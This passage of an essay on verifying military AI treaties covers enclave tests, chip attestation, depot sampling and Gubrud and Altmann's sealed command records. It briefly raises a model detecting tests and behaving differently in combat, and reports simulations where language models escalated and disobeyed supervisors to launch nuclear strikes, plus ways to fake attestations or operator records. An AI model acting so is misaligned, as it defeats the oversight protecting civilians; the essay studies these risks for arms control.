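War weakens even the limit of 1 in 1,000, because the enclave tests the system on past battlefield conditions. Smoke and bomb damage change how buildings look, jamming can degrade the data that reaches the software, and hospitals move. The enemy also tries to deceive the system. An army might paint a red cross on a command post, and the other army might then retrain its system to ignore red crosses. A statistical limit applies only to situations like those in the sample, but each side tries to expose the other's software to situations unlike any in its training or tests.

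Experts from the United States, China, India and Europe reached similar conclusions in a Track II dialogue. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices they agreed on. The experts advise armies to test AI systems under conditions as close as possible to real operations, look for new hazards when those conditions change significantly, and keep testing after deployment. This advice is for armies testing their own weapons. Between enemies, every new test would also need the other side's cooperation.

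Even a perfectly representative set of images would prove little if the model could detect that it was being tested and behaved differently in combat.

### Checking the weapons in the field

Passing the test matters only if the weapons in service run the model that passed. Each drone could carry a chip that attests to its software, much as the enclave does. Commercial services already offer something similar. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose published policy lists the approved versions of the model and its instructions. Customers can check the service's attestation against that list.

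Inspectors could visit a depot, pick drones at random and compare their attestations with the deposited hash. If 5% of the drones ran different software, checking 59 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors would see less of a weapon if they examined only the parts that use AI, as Mittelsteadt (2021) suggests in *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University. They could find those parts by looking for AI chips and tracing what the chips control.

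An undeclared depot would defeat these checks, because a random sample covers only the drones that the army presents. The enemy can partly fill this gap by examining drones that fall on its territory. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that mass production leads to mass losses, and that investigators can recover flight logs, video and hardware from the wrecks. If they managed to extract the model from a captured drone, they could also compare its hash with the deposited one. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and armies have good reasons for both.

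Two small states at war would probably both buy their chips abroad. A manufacturer that helped one of them could certify a false attestation, and the other could not easily detect it. Requiring attestations from two chips made in different countries would make this harder, because a state would then need both manufacturers' help to cheat. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which uses enclaves for safety tests of civilian models, acknowledges the same dependence on hardware makers.

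Every change to the software changes the hash. An army that adjusts its targeting model each week to new camouflage would need a new test each week or have to fight with an old version. Engineers could avoid this by putting the hospital rule in a separate program that can only veto targets. The army could then change the rest of its software while inspectors tested and hashed only the veto program. Inspectors would also have to check that nothing can bypass this program, and the army would have to update it when hospitals moved.

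### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, since switching one on may take only a software change. They proposed instead proving after each attack that a person had ordered it. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014) states the general principle that it is more practical to verify that people were in control than that autonomous weapons do not exist.

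Their scheme works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the responsible commander identify themselves with physical keys, without which the weapon does not work.
2. The army keeps the record. A "glass box", a device whose design both sides know, stores only a hash of it and the time of the attack command.
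3. The station sends this code to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the codes.
5. If someone questions an attack, the army hands over the record. The inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the one they hold.

The army therefore cannot invent a record afterwards. In the meantime, the codes reveal little except how many attacks it made and when, which the enemy mostly knows already.

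In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposed that inspectors ask for records only once they no longer matter to the fighting, after some months but probably not much more than a year. Inspectors would choose attacks at random or follow up suspicious ones, such as those involving a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm with more groups than the available operators could steer. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible, since armies already routinely record remote-controlled attacks.

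However, eleven years after the original proposal, he still listed the glass boxes among the things engineers need to develop and test, and called for a systematic study of ways to cheat. He blames a lack of political will, probably rightly, but drones have also changed since 2013 in ways that make the scheme harder to use. The glass box on the weapon needs a radio link at the moment of attack, and jamming often cuts that link. If an operator marks a target and the drone follows it alone, the control station would still have a record of the choice. If a drone searches a distant area and finds its own target, no such record can exist. The rule would forbid drones of this second kind, and an army that depends on them is unlikely to agree to it.

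Gubrud and Altmann also admit that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult. A computer could issue the command while the station recorded an old video of someone's hands. Even a genuine video cannot show whether the operator thought about the target or just approved everything that appeared on the screen.

The records have a great advantage over tests in an enclave because they come from the war itself. If inspectors drew 3,000 records at random and found an approval in each and no hospital among the targets, the limit of 1 in 1,000 would apply to that period's real attacks, including those affected by smoke and camouflage. This works only if the army recorded every attack. The enemy can help check this because it knows when and where it was hit and can ask for the matching record. The army might answer that the explosion came from an ordinary artillery shell, but drone fragments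 at the site could be evidence against that. These checks happen too late to protect people in a hospital that was attacked, but they could help a government decide whether to keep the agreement.

### Who should develop the methods

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that there is not yet an adequate way to verify military AI and that AI researchers must take a leading role in finding one. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the American institution where Kowitt and colleagues tested their barrier, but write in their own names. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can repeat and compare with objective standards. No measurement of an AI model can yet show beforehand whether it will do harm. Research into how models work internally might one day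 make this possible, but its results do not yet convince all experts.

Fujimoto and Benz are mainly worried about models that advise on war and peace. They cite simulations in which language models made decisions for governments. All five models in one study tended to escalate, and in another some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. If two states signed a treaty and both relied on such advisers, neither could tell whether the other's adviser would push the other state to break it. Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control specialists lack the technical knowledge to solve this, so AI researchers have to work with them on defining and detecting dangerous capabilities. Until they succeed, Fujimoto and Benz consider human oversight critical, and they suggest that each state may be safer if its enemies keep people in charge of their weapons.

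The paper also presents objections to its own position. Some critics think arms control exposes a country's weaknesses to its enemies, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Others argue that it can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, or that it is futile because it leaves the underlying conflict unchanged. A practical objection is that decades of negotiation have produced no system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, because the research is spread across many governments and companies worldwide and mostly has peaceful uses as well. Military AI shares these problems, and its software also changes faster and is harder to see.

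Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent and that every side will have to compromise. That is a reason to do the research, but it doesn't show that the research can succeed. Their claim that no adequate method exists is strongest for predicting what a model will do and weaker for checking whether an officer approved a strike, because the method Gubrud and Altmann propose for this needs only cameras, clocks and hashes. Their method still lacks a working prototype and an army willing to try it.

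Some AI researchers have begun work on ways to check AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights, and discussed enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and other methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Engineers could develop most of these tools on civilian models, as Google and AVERI did, and publish how they work. Testing whether the tools withstand an enemy would be much harder, because it requires a team with a government's resources to try to break them. Two rivals at peace could each run such an attack on a joint design, using a harmless model, and compare their findings.
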